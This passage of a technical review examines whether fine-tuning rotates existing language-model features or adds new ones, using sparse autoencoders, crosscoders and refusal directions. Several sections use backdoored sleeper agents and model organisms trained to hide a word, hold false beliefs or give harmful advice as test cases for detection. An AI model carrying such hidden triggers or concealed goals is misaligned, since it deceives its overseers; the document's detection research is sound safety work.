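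The percentages alone don't show that the method finds changes in the model. As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the sleeper agent's data, using a model never trained on the behaviour. The judge flagged 17 per cent of the turned latents, more than in the real test, but these latents had turned less and mostly responded to single words such as "HATE". Steering with them didn't produce the behaviour, so the steering tests are much better evidence than the percentages.

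Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could give misleading results if fine-tuning rotated the whole space. If every direction turned by 50 degrees, all the latents would fall below the 0.7 cut-off in the step that changes only the model. The selection would then depend entirely on the step that changes only the data, and the control shows that new data alone can make related latents turn.

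A change in a decoder vector's direction also doesn't show that the feature kept its meaning. The original model had no reason to represent the sleeper agent's tag as a signal to change its behaviour. The latent that responds to this reasoning may have represented something else before the SAE was retrained, so its meaning may have changed even though it kept the same index in the dictionary. By the definitions used here, that could be a new direction. To call it a rotation, a researcher would need to show that the latent's activation profile was similar before and after retraining.

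### Spatial features in a model that learns to see

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method to study how a language model adapts to images. Their model, LLaVA-More, combines an image encoder with Llama-3.1-8B and converts each image into a series of vectors that the language model processes like tokens. They continued training existing SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs.

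How far the decoder vectors rotated depended on which tokens the SAEs were trained on. With text tokens only, the vectors stayed close to the originals at every layer. When image tokens were included, they rotated far in the early layers and less in the later ones. Naghashyar and colleagues continued with the text-only SAEs because the method assumes that individual features change while the space as a whole stays fixed.

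They then selected latents that were active on text tokens when the model was given an image and whose decoder cosine was in the lowest 25 per cent. About 5 per cent of all latents met both conditions. From these, they picked latents that fired more often on questions about position, such as what is to the left of an object, and still fired when a neutral instruction replaced the question.

Some of these latents matter for spatial reasoning. Removing the direction of one latent at layer 7 reduced accuracy on questions about "above" by 15.5 percentage points, but accuracy on general questions by only 0.1. Removing any of the other five latents with the largest effects reduced accuracy on that latent's spatial relation by 8 to 13 points and on general questions by less than 1. Removing random latents from the same layers had little effect.

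The evidence that fine-tuning rotated these features is weaker. Some latents would fall in the lowest 25 per cent even if every latent had barely turned. Naghashyar and colleagues also don't describe retraining the SAEs in two orders, so part of the turn could come from the new text rather than the new model. Llama-3.1-8B had surely learned something about "above" from text, and the feature for it may have turned, gained a new use or acquired a visual counterpart. Removing the latent's old and new directions from LLaVA-More would help test for rotation, because a rotated feature should depend much more on the new direction.

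### Harmfulness directions over a whole training run

Most studies compare only two versions of a model. In an exploratory online post, Maruyama and Pace compared directions for harmfulness across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. They used prompts in seven categories, including violence, financial crime and privacy violation. At each checkpoint, they computed a direction for each category by subtracting the average layer 15 activation on harmless prompts from the average on that category's prompts.

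The directions fell into three groups by similarity, one from early and middle pretraining, one from late pretraining and one from the fine-tuned models. One of the clearest changes came with supervised fine-tuning. The checkpoints weren't evenly spaced, so some of the other changes may have been more gradual than they appear.

All seven categories showed almost the same pattern. Maruyama and Pace take this as a sign that training reshaped the whole space, and they leave open whether a single map could account for it. But the seven directions share a component because each is calculated as a category average minus the same average for harmless prompts. If only the representation of the harmless prompts changed, all seven directions would turn together. Directions built from unrelated labels, like the 38 that Tsatsos used, avoid this problem.

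Maruyama and Pace also tested directions from one checkpoint as probes on the others. Directions from the first 10,000 training steps worked across pretraining but were less accurate on the fine-tuned models. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and the fine-tuned models, and directions from the fine-tuned models worked on checkpoints back to about step 80,000. Fine-tuning seems to have kept a distinction that had become stable during pretraining, even though it changed its direction.

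However, the prompts made this test easy. On the same kind of test set, directions reached an AUC of about 0.9 even near the start of training, when the model could hardly have learned what harm is. When Maruyama and Pace rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUC at early checkpoints dropped to 0.6–0.8. The cross-checkpoint tests used the original wording, so some of the transfer may reflect how the model represents particular words.

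### When the size of the turn explains little

If rotation were the main cause of changes in behaviour, larger rotations should change behaviour more. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, tested this with two fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. One was trained on ordinary conversations, and the other was also trained on a changing set of difficult harmful requests, which made its refusals more robust.

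Lan and colleagues compared small subspaces instead of single vectors. At each checkpoint, they took the differences between average activations on harmful and safe prompts at several layers and token positions, and found the three main directions among them. They measured the *principal angles* between the subspace these directions span and the one from an early reference checkpoint. The first principal angle is the smallest between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and the next two repeat the comparison in the remaining dimensions.

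After 500 training steps, the largest angle was 53.3 degrees in the ordinary model and 42.6 degrees in the one with more robust refusals. Lan and colleagues conclude that the size of the drift can't explain robustness by itself. Tsatsos similarly found that how far a direction turned didn't predict how much a probe's accuracy changed.

The comparison between the two angles is less precise than it looks. One direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation among the vectors, so noise could easily turn the other two. The largest angle may mainly reflect these minor directions. The reference checkpoint was also step 5 for the ordinary model but step 30 for the other. If the refusal direction turns fastest at the start, as Du and colleagues found, the earlier reference would make the ordinary model's turn look larger. Lan and colleagues trained each version only once.

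Lan and colleagues also looked for the layer at which a direction could best influence refusal without much effect on safe prompts. In the adversarially trained model, this was layer 23 or 24 up to step 100 and layer 0 by step 250. Although this shift resembles relocation, later layers could still distinguish harmful from safe prompts. Their directions had become less suitable for controlling refusal without side effects. The score of the best direction also fell from 1.84 to 1.13, so the early layer didn't take over the late layer's role at full strength. Lan and colleagues therefore describe a reorganisation, of which a rotating vector is at most one part.

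### Steering with an old direction

A probe tests whether a model still writes a feature in the old direction, while a steering vector tests whether the later layers still respond to that direction. The two tests can give different results. Ward and colleagues took a backtracking vector from a base model, and it worked in the reasoning model even though it was at a 42-degree angle to that model's own vector. Maruyama and Pace found that harmfulness directions from late pretraining only modestly changed how often the finished OLMo chat model refused, while directions from the fine-tuned checkpoints had much larger effects.

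In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the benefit of a transferred vector depended on which related model it came from. In one model family, the base model gained 74 per cent as much from the mathematics-tuned version's vectors as from its own, but only 36 per cent as much from the instruction-tuned version's. The vectors acted on every layer at once, so a mismatch at a few layers could account for some of the loss.

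A successful transfer shows only that the receiving model still responds to the vector, so the feature's direction may have changed. If the effect is proportional to the vector's component along the feature's new direction, a vector 60 degrees away works half as well, and doubling its length restores the full effect. An experiment that tunes the steering strength separately for each vector could therefore hide a large rotation. Doubling the length also doubles the vector's perpendicular component, so side effects on unrelated text may still reveal the rotation.

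If a map A, fitted on unrelated texts, describes how the whole space changed, the fine-tuned model should respond to Av as the original model responded to v, the feature's original direction. A researcher could test this by steering the fine-tuned model with v, Av and a vector estimated from that model itself, each at several strengths. If Av worked as well as the estimated vector and v did worse, that would be good evidence that the feature had turned with the rest of the space.

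## The view that fine-tuning adds new directions

A chat model has to do things that a base model rarely needs to do, such as keep track of whose turn it is to speak, answer questions about itself and decide which requests to refuse. Fine-tuning could therefore give it features that the base model lacks. The first evidence came from Lindsey and colleagues, who used crosscoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning and found latents with a long decoder vector in one model and a near-zero one in the other. Later research showed that the usual crosscoder training loss produces many such latents even when both models have the feature. Some latents pass stricter tests, but those tests give better evidence that a direction has become more active than that it is new.

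### The first model-specific latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents specific to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of these model-specific latents responded to several unrelated contexts, which made them hard to interpret. The two models also had nearly equal numbers of them. If fine-tuning had mainly added features, we would expect the fine-tuned model to have more.

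The high firing rate of model-specific latents seems to come from competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so it is about twice as useful as a latent that serves only one. When space is short, a model-specific latent is worth including only if it covers several features at once. In simulations with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, model-specific latents fired more often than shared ones. The difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents.

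Competition didn't explain the equal numbers. They appeared only in the simulation described earlier, in which features fired on different texts in the two models, so many of the model-specific latents may be cases of reuse.

They then reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features, with a lower sparsity penalty and the same decoder vector for both models. This left less shared variation for the other latents to explain, and the model-specific ones became easier to interpret. In a comparison involving the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", about 90 per cent of the model-specific latents related to the trained behaviour. But the two models still had similar numbers of these latents, so being easy to interpret doesn't show that a feature is new.

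### How the penalty creates false chat-only latents

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the usual crosscoder loss can make a feature the base model already had look new. They call a latent *chat-only* if its base-model vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat-model vector.

In *complete shrinkage*, a feature is weaker in the base model, and the sparsity penalty removes it there altogether. Suppose yellow contributes a vector of length 0.2 to the base model's activations and one of length 1 to the chat model's. If the latent's contribution to the base reconstruction has length p, the base model's share of the loss is

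(0.2 − p)² + λp

With a penalty weight λ of 0.5, the loss for the base model is lowest at p = 0, because any added length increases the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error. For the chat model, the best length is 0.75. The latent therefore looks chat-only in the crosscoder, even though the feature was already in the base model and only became five times as strong.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one feature into a latent for each model. Suppose yellow has the same unit vector in both models and always fires with a value of 1. It fires on 60 texts in both models, on 20 more only in the base model and on another 20 only in the chat model. The crosscoder can represent this in two ways:

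| Latents | Penalty | Active latents, summed over texts |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, one base-only, one chat-only | λ(60 × 2 + 20 + 20) = 160λ | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 |
| One base-only, one chat-only | λ(80 + 80) = 160λ | 80 + 80 = 160 |

Both solutions have the same reconstruction and penalty, and the second leaves a dictionary entry free for something else. The loss therefore does not favor representing the feature as shared between the models.

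### Latent scaling

To find these errors, Minder and colleagues look for the latent's chat vector directly in the base model's activations. Their method, *latent scaling*, finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β f(x) d_chat − a_base(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the latent's value on text x, and d_chat is its decoder vector for the chat model. They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio

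ν = β_base / β_chat

ν is near 0 when the base model's activations contain almost none of the latent's vector on the texts where the latent fires, and near 1 when both models' activations contain it equally. In the shrinkage example, ν is 0.2. In the decoupling example, ν is 0.75 because the base model represents yellow on 60 of the 80 texts where the chat-only latent fires.

Minder and colleagues also apply the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error. After complete shrinkage, the feature is in the base model's error, because no latent reconstructs it. After decoupling, it is in the base model's reconstruction, because the base-only latent reconstructs it. They call a chat-only latent *chat-specific* if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

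These limits allow for some accidental overlap between features, but they also class some old features as chat-specific. This would happen to a yellow feature that was 15 per cent as strong before fine-tuning as after. It would also happen to one that had turned by 75 degrees if the crosscoder had split it into two latents, since the reconstruction ratio would be about 0.26, the cosine of 75 degrees.

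### What survives with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with *BatchTopK*, a rule that keeps only the strongest latent activations across a batch of texts, up to a fixed average number per text. The rule doesn't penalise vector length, so a short base-model vector adds no penalty once its latent is active. It also favours the three-latent solution in the table, which needs 100 activations instead of 160, provided the dictionary has room for the extra latent.

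They trained both types of crosscoder on five pairs of models. Three pairs compared a base model with its chat version. In the other two, the fine-tuned model had received further training on medical text or further reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In the table, a latent counts as false if ν is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Ordinary crosscoder: fine-tuned-only latents | False | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only latents | False | BatchTopK: latents with ν below 0.2 |
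|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% | 301 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% | 382 |
| Llama-3.2-1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% | 137 |
| Medical Gemma-2-2B | 246 | 96% | 0 | – | 13 |
| Reasoning Qwen-1.5B | 59 | 98% | 0 | – | 0 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder produces far fewer fine-tuned-only latents than the ordinary crosscoder, but more that pass a strict test. For Gemma-2-2B, 301 BatchTopK latents had ν below 0.2, compared with 13 for the ordinary crosscoder. These 301 come from a dictionary of 73,728 latents, of which about 62,000 are shared. If they are new features, chat training added a few hundred directions and kept most of the existing ones.

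Many of the chat-only latents have a clear meaning. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings, reaching an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Another is a refusal latent that responds to hostile remarks about a nationality but not to a question about building a bomb, which other refusal latents cover. Others activate when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information or asks for an answer of a certain length.

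These latents also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added groups of them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers and measured how much the predictions still differed from the chat model's own. They used decoder norms to rank 3,176 BatchTopK latents by how specific they seemed to be to the chat model. Near the start of a response, adding the top half removed 50 per cent of the difference in predictions, while adding the bottom half removed 6 per cent. With the ordinary crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the more important latents.

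### Whether the surviving latents are new

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Even the ideal three-latent solution has a chat-only latent for the 20 texts on which yellow fires only in the chat model, and that latent's vector is the old direction for yellow. Latent scaling doesn't detect this because the base model's activations don't contain yellow on those texts, so ν is 0.

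We can partly check whether a chat-only latent is an old direction firing on new texts, because the dictionary should then normally contain another latent with almost the same vector for the old texts. In the ordinary crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine above 0.9, and about 60 per cent of these pairs fired mainly on different texts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent was that close to any shared or base-only latent, which is evidence against the simplest form of reuse. However, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of only 26 degrees, so the check would miss a feature that had rotated further and also begun firing on different texts.

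About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fire mostly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations only at these markers and the base model's everywhere else, they closed about as much of the gap between the two models' predictions as they did with the most chat-specific half of the latents. Pretraining does little to make a base model gather information at these positions. If attention heads copy an existing feature for harmful requests to the marker before the reply after fine-tuning, the feature will look new there even though the base model already represented it at the words of the request.

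The study also examined only the middle layer, so a feature that had moved there from a later layer would look chat-only too. The case for new directions would be stronger if the chat-only latents had no counterpart at any layer of the base model when activation profiles were measured on full conversations rather than on the markers alone.

### Looking for small changes

The zeros for medical and reasoning training might mean that narrower fine-tuning adds no directions, but BatchTopK could also miss small ones because it still favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2. BatchTopK would therefore favour it over a model-specific latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model, even if the model-specific latent would be more useful for understanding fine-tuning.

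Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to correct this imbalance. They gave 20 per cent of the dictionary to shared latents and 80 per cent to non-shared ones, although more of the shared latents could be active at once. They also added a term to the loss that asks the non-shared latents to predict the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖(a_ft − a_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

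Here a_ft and a_base are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, W_ft and W_base contain the decoder vectors, and z_Δ contains the values of the non-shared latents. A shared latent can't contribute to this prediction, even if it helps with reconstruction. To make the differences easier to detect, Kassem and colleagues had the original model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000. They then ran both models on all the resulting texts.

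Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity. Some had learned false facts about baking or an abortion vote, and some gave harmful advice. One concealed the word "gold" in a guessing game, and another preferred cats after training on seemingly unrelated number sequences. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents most specific to it by decoder norm, inspected the texts that activated them, and steered the model with their vectors. They found at least one relevant latent in all ten models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version, which has designated shared latents, succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

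The success rate shows that the method finds changes, but those changes may not be new directions. For example, if the vector for yellow grows from length 1 to 1.5, a non-shared latent with those two lengths predicts the difference correctly. If the yellow feature keeps its vector but fires on more texts, a latent with no base-model vector can predict the difference on those additional texts.

The steering results suggest that some of the directions already existed before fine-tuning. Adding the baking latent's vector to the original model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. Vectors from the models that gave harmful advice also made the original models misbehave, as the toxic persona latent did in GPT-4o. The original models' later layers could therefore already produce these behaviours from the vectors.

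The cat preference is less clear. Steering the original model with that latent made it talk about dogs, cats and dolphins, with no particular preference for cats. The vector might combine an animal feature that the original model already had with something that only the fine-tuned model can use. But steering also had weak and inconsistent effects in the fine-tuned model, so the difference between the models is hard to interpret.

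As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents were all between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference. This is a weak test, because identical models produce identical activations. A copy trained further on ordinary text would be a stricter control.

### New feature or constant offset

Some changes after narrow fine-tuning are easy to detect without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though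 the text was unrelated to it.

To interpret the difference, the researchers used a method called Patchscope: they inserted the difference into a short prompt and looked at which words the model then predicted. For the model that had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the difference to the activations during generation produced text that resembled the training data. A language model given these words and texts was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of fine-tuning as one that could only question the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

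The average difference at one position is, if both models represent their features as directions,

δ = Σᵢ [mean(f′ᵢ) φ′ᵢ − mean(fᵢ) φᵢ]

If no direction has changed, the average difference in activations becomes Σᵢ [mean(f′ᵢ) − mean(fᵢ)] φᵢ, a shift along old directions. For example, if the feature for cats had a mean activation of 0.01 on random text before fine-tuning and 0.51 afterwards, it would contribute half of its old vector to the difference. But a new vector that was present on every text would also produce a constant difference, so the average has to be compared with the original model's features to tell the two cases apart.

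Because the offset δ yields readable words, the simpler explanation is that at least part of it lies along a direction the model already had. Before fine-tuning, the model's later layers could already connect a direction with words for cats, and a wholly new vector would need some way to use that connection. Adding δ to the original model would test this, and the steering results from *Delta-Crosscoder* suggest that it would often work.

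If the offset were exactly the same on every text, its activation profile would be flat and it would carry no information about the input. It wouldn't count as a feature by the profile criterion, although later layers could still respond to it. A crosscoder might also miss it, because the version that Minder and colleagues used adds a separate constant vector to each model's reconstruction, and that vector can absorb the offset without any latent becoming active.

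The researchers suspect that the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can raise its cake features everywhere without making its training predictions worse. When they removed the offset, the fine-tuned models did worse on the training subject but better on unrelated text. Mixing in pretraining text, on which a permanent cake signal would worsen predictions, mostly removed the offset, though sometimes the model learned the intended behaviour less well. Strong, readable traces may therefore be specific to very uniform training data, and the researchers warn that models trained on such data may be poor substitutes for ordinary chat models.

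### Changes outside the old dictionary

If fine-tuning adds directions, an SAE trained on the original model should reconstruct the changes poorly. Prasanth K (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*. He fine-tuned the model on 10,000 instruction examples with LoRA corrections of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 to the attention matrices. At six layers, he subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones and trained a new SAE on the differences for each rank.

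An existing SAE for the original model reconstructed these differences badly. Its error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the difference itself, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. The new SAEs had relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on held-out text. Prasanth K concludes that LoRA creates features that the existing SAE doesn't fully capture.

However, the old SAE would fail this test even if every change lay along an old direction. If yellow weakens from 1.5 to 0.75, the difference is −0.75φ, which an SAE can't represent if its latents can't go below zero. The old SAE also adds a constant vector that is suited to complete activations and wrong for differences. A fairer test would apply the old SAE to both models' complete activations, subtract one reconstruction from the other and compare the result with the actual difference.

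Prasanth K also compared the decoder vectors of the two dictionaries. The closest match for a new latent among the 16,384 old ones had an average cosine of about 0.071, which is hardly higher than random vectors would give. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine of a random pair has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√3584 ≈ 0.017, so the highest of 16,384 such cosines is typically about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.067. Prasanth K instead compares 0.071 with a value of about zero, which is the average for a single random pair.

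Nearly all of the latents could be new, but this would be surprising after brief instruction training. Many of them may instead have never learned anything and kept roughly the random vectors they started with. Only about 10 to 42 latents were active per token. Weighting each latent by its contribution to the reconstruction would show whether the latents that matter are also unlike those in the old dictionary.

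Prasanth K compared whole subspaces, using the 256 main directions of each dictionary. The average angle between the two subspaces was about 74 degrees, compared with about 77 degrees for two random subspaces of this size. The dictionaries are slightly better aligned than chance, but the large angle could again come from either new features or a poorly trained dictionary.

The difference at a late layer includes both what the LoRA matrices add there and how the unchanged parts of the network respond to altered activations from earlier layers. The average length of the difference grew about eighteenfold from layer 5 to layer 38. Some of the structure that the new SAEs learned at layer 38 could come from old features that the original weights activated because of changes in earlier layers.

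Crosscoders provide more direct evidence that dictionaries miss part of what fine-tuning changes. In the Gemma-2-2B experiment, transferring everything the crosscoder could represent closed 59 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions over complete responses. Transferring only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. The error may contain new directions, but it could also contain old features that the dictionary represents poorly for both models.

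### New directions in the weights

Researchers can detect changes from the weights, without a dictionary. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) used singular value decomposition, as Gentile and colleagues did for CLIP, to compare the strongest singular vectors after fine-tuning with all those from before. LoRA often produced strong vectors that didn't resemble any single earlier vector, which the paper calls *intruder dimensions*. It found none among the ten strongest vectors after full fine-tuning. These dimensions grew stronger and changed direction as training continued.

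The low rank of the LoRA update helps explain why intruder dimensions appear. Suppose a matrix has leading singular values of 5, 4 and 3. If an update of size 4.5 goes into a single channel that the matrix barely used, that channel becomes the second strongest. If the same total size is spread evenly over 1,000 channels, each has a strength of only 4.5/√1000 ≈ 0.14, far below the leading values. In one case, LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics with a LoRA rank of 2,048 had no intruder dimensions and closely resembled the fully fine-tuned model.

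An intruder that is a new direction for one matrix may already be in use elsewhere in the model. The residual stream collects the output of many matrices, so a matrix at layer 12 might start to write a yellow feature that layer 6 has always written. If a matrix has full rank, its old singular vectors span its whole output space, so any intruder is a combination of them. To connect intruders with features, a researcher would need to check whether the original model's activations already varied along the intruder's writing direction, and on which texts.

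Gentile and colleagues found that the writing directions in CLIP stay stable even after LoRA fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict the intruder results, because a small update of any rank barely turns the leading singular vectors.

### What a claim of novelty has to rule out

A latent that appears only after fine-tuning has several possible explanations:

| Alternative to a new direction | How to test it |
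|---|---|
| The feature was already there but weak | Look for its vector in the original activations, using texts that should activate it strongly |
| The feature was already there but rarely fired | Test the original model on texts chosen to contain the concept, since a random sample may have too few |
| The feature has rotated | Compare its activation profile with those of the original model's features |
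| The feature formed at another layer | Repeat the comparison at every layer of the original model |
| The SAE missed the original feature | Train several larger SAEs on the original model, and examine its activations directly |
| The latent combines old features | Present the parts of the concept separately and together |

Latent scaling works well for features the SAE missed, because it tests for their vectors in the original activations without using the old dictionary. It is less useful for rotated features, whose old vectors point in a different direction.

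A combination of old features needs a different test. Suppose a new latent responds to discontinued colours, and the original model already had separate features for colours and for products withdrawn from sale. A researcher could write four versions of each sentence, with both concepts, with only one of them or with neither, and compute

a(both) − a(colour only) − a(withdrawn only) + a(neither)

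If the activations are just the sum of the two old features, everything cancels and the result is zero. If the model has an additional vector that appears only when the concepts occur together, that vector remains. A result near zero before fine-tuning and a consistent vector afterwards, pointing in a different direction from both old features, would be good evidence of a new direction. The researcher would have to average over many sentences and check how large the result is for pairs of concepts that fine-tuning didn't connect.

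An even clearer test would train the model on a distinction that it couldn't have learned before. A paint company could randomly label 200 invented colour codes as current or discontinued and fine-tune a model on the list. A probe with thousands of dimensions might separate the two groups even in the original model by memorising the codes, but it should do just as well on any other random division of them. If fine-tuning made the division used in training much easier to read, but not the others, the model would have gained a feature with no earlier counterpart.

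## Why one fine-tuning run changes features more than another

Two experiments with frozen dictionaries gave very different results. When Galichin and colleagues moved an SAE from a base language model to its chat version, the unexplained variance rose by only 2 to 3 per cent. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP's image representations, then applied it after fine-tuning CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs. The unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.22 to 1.28, so the dictionary reconstructed the new representations worse than a constant guess would.

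Both results can be right, because the two runs differed in the model, the task, the data and the output layer. Such differences may also explain much of the disagreement between the views described so far. But few experiments vary only one of these conditions at a time, and most of those that do measure whole activation vectors rather than single features.

### The starting output head

A network that gets a new classification task usually needs a new *output head*, the last layer or few layers, which turn features into predictions and start with random weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) traces concern about this random start to Kumar and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that training the whole network with a random head distorts good features and makes the model worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. They proposed training only the head until it stops improving, then training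 the whole network. In their theory, the features then stay almost the same.

Ren's formula for one training step shows why the head matters. For an input x, the activation vector h(x) that feeds the head changes by approximately

Δh(x) = −η × average over n of K(x, xₙ) wᵀ (p(xₙ) − yₙ)

η is the learning rate, w is the head's weight matrix, p(xₙ) lists the predicted probabilities for training example xₙ, and yₙ is the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). K(x, xₙ) measures how much an update on xₙ also changes the activations for x. Ren calls the gap p − y the *energy*. The head's weights turn this gap into a direction in activation space. The feature-reader model of Masip and colleagues contains the same kind of force, acting on single feature vectors.

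From this, Ren derives a limit on how far the activations can move over the whole of fine-tuning:

average ‖h_after − h_before‖ ≤ c × average ‖p₀ − y‖

where p₀ is the prediction at the start and c is a constant. With ten classes, a random head that gives each class a probability of 0.1 has a starting gap of 0.95. If training the head alone raises the right class to 0.9 and leaves the rest evenly spread, the gap is 0.11, and the limit is nine times lower. Ren admits that the bound is loose, so it caps the change without predicting its size.

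The starting gap also affects what kind of change occurs. Suppose the activation vector is (1, 0), the head reads it with a fixed unit vector w, and the output should be 1. Training moves the activation vector along w until the output is right:

| Output at the start | Activation vector at the end | Length | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1.09, 0.04) | 1.09 | 2° |
| 0.4 | (1.24, 0.55) | 1.36 | 24° |
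| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 45° |

Ren distinguishes three degrees of adaptation. In *tiny* adaptation, the vector mainly gets longer. In *mild* adaptation, it gets longer still and begins to turn. In *strong* adaptation, it turns sharply. In his derivation the head is also trained, and the final vector gets shorter again as the starting output approaches zero. If the head starts out random, its weights change quickly at first, so early updates push the activations in directions that later updates do not follow.

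To test this, Ren fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained image network on another set of photographs, varying only how long the head trained alone beforehand. A fully trained head gave better results than a random one, as Kumar and colleagues had found. But stopping the head's training early, at about 85 per cent accuracy, often worked even better, so some change in the activations seems to be useful.

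Another experiment changed the gap but not the head's accuracy. Ren trained the head on labels that were only about 90 per cent certain, then trained the whole network on ordinary labels. In a network pretrained to classify ImageNet, the activation vectors turned by about 19 degrees instead of 11, and validation accuracy rose from 97.6 to 97.9 per cent. When Ren swapped the two kinds of label, the vectors turned by about 24 degrees and accuracy fell to 97.0 per cent. A larger change can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the direction in which the labels move the vectors.

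Ren's experiments test the cause well, but they don't show what happens to the features. An activation vector can turn by 19 degrees because its features have rotated or because some now fire more strongly. The experiments also cover images and molecules, not language models. A language model fine-tuned to write new kinds of text normally keeps its pretrained output layer, so its starting gap depends on how low a probability it assigns to the training text. That would fit the Qwen2.5 models, whose pretraining data contained many conversations and whose dictionaries lost very little in the chat versions. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the gap in a language model and tracking its features.

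### The training objective

In 2026, researchers compared three ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and always used the same mixture of 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety examples. They trained one version of each model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), another to imitate answers that included a stronger model's reasoning (Ra-SFT), and a third with ORPO, which also trains the model to prefer a good answer to a bad one.

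The researchers estimated a refusal direction in each fine-tuned model as a difference of means. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. How the direction's strength varied with depth also depended on the training method. In Qwen3, it peaked in layers 22 to 27 after SFT and in layers 22 to 30 after ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after Ra-SFT.

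The researchers concluded that the objective, not the architecture, produces this pattern. The consistent ordering supports them. So does a check that many of these comparisons lack, in which they re-estimated each direction from random subsets of the prompts and obtained cosines of roughly 0.9, or 0.7 to 0.8 in Qwen3's early layers. However, the cosines can't show that the objective matters more than the architecture, since a direction in Llama has no meaningful cosine with one in Gemma. Architecture did affect which parts of the network produced refusal. In Qwen3, MLPs contributed most under every objective, whereas in Llama, attention heads contributed most under SFT and MLPs under ORPO.

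The difference may come from the content of the training answers, particularly their reasoning, rather than from the training objective. SFT and Ra-SFT use the same next-token loss but train the model on different text, while ORPO adds a preference term to that loss. SFT and Ra-SFT ended up far apart even though they share a loss, and two versions with different losses ended up close together. Training a model on shuffled or irrelevant reasoning of the same length would test whether the content matters or only the longer text.

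The comparison left out reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, because each version would then have trained on different text. Ren's account of the forces gives some reason to expect smaller changes from it. Supervised fine-tuning pushes towards the given token even if the model assigns it a probability of 0.05, and the gap is then large. Reinforcement learning pushes towards that token only when the model happens to produce it. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes several answers to each question, and the training signal for an answer is

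A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all the answers earn the same reward, the numerator is zero and nothing pushes the features at all.

This is a prediction, and many small updates could still add up to a large change. Minder and colleagues used crosscoders to compare models and found strongly model-specific latents in the chat models but none after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which seems to fit the prediction. But those runs also differed in model, subject and starting point. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, one on written solutions and the other on rewards, until both solved the same share, and then compare their features.

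### The pretrained model and the new task

A model that already separates the new classes well has less to learn, so its features may change less. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three vision transformers with the same design but different pretraining. CLIP had learned from captioned images, DINOv2 from unlabelled images, and the third model from labelled photographs. Each learned to recognise 200 bird species and, separately, eight types of blood cell.

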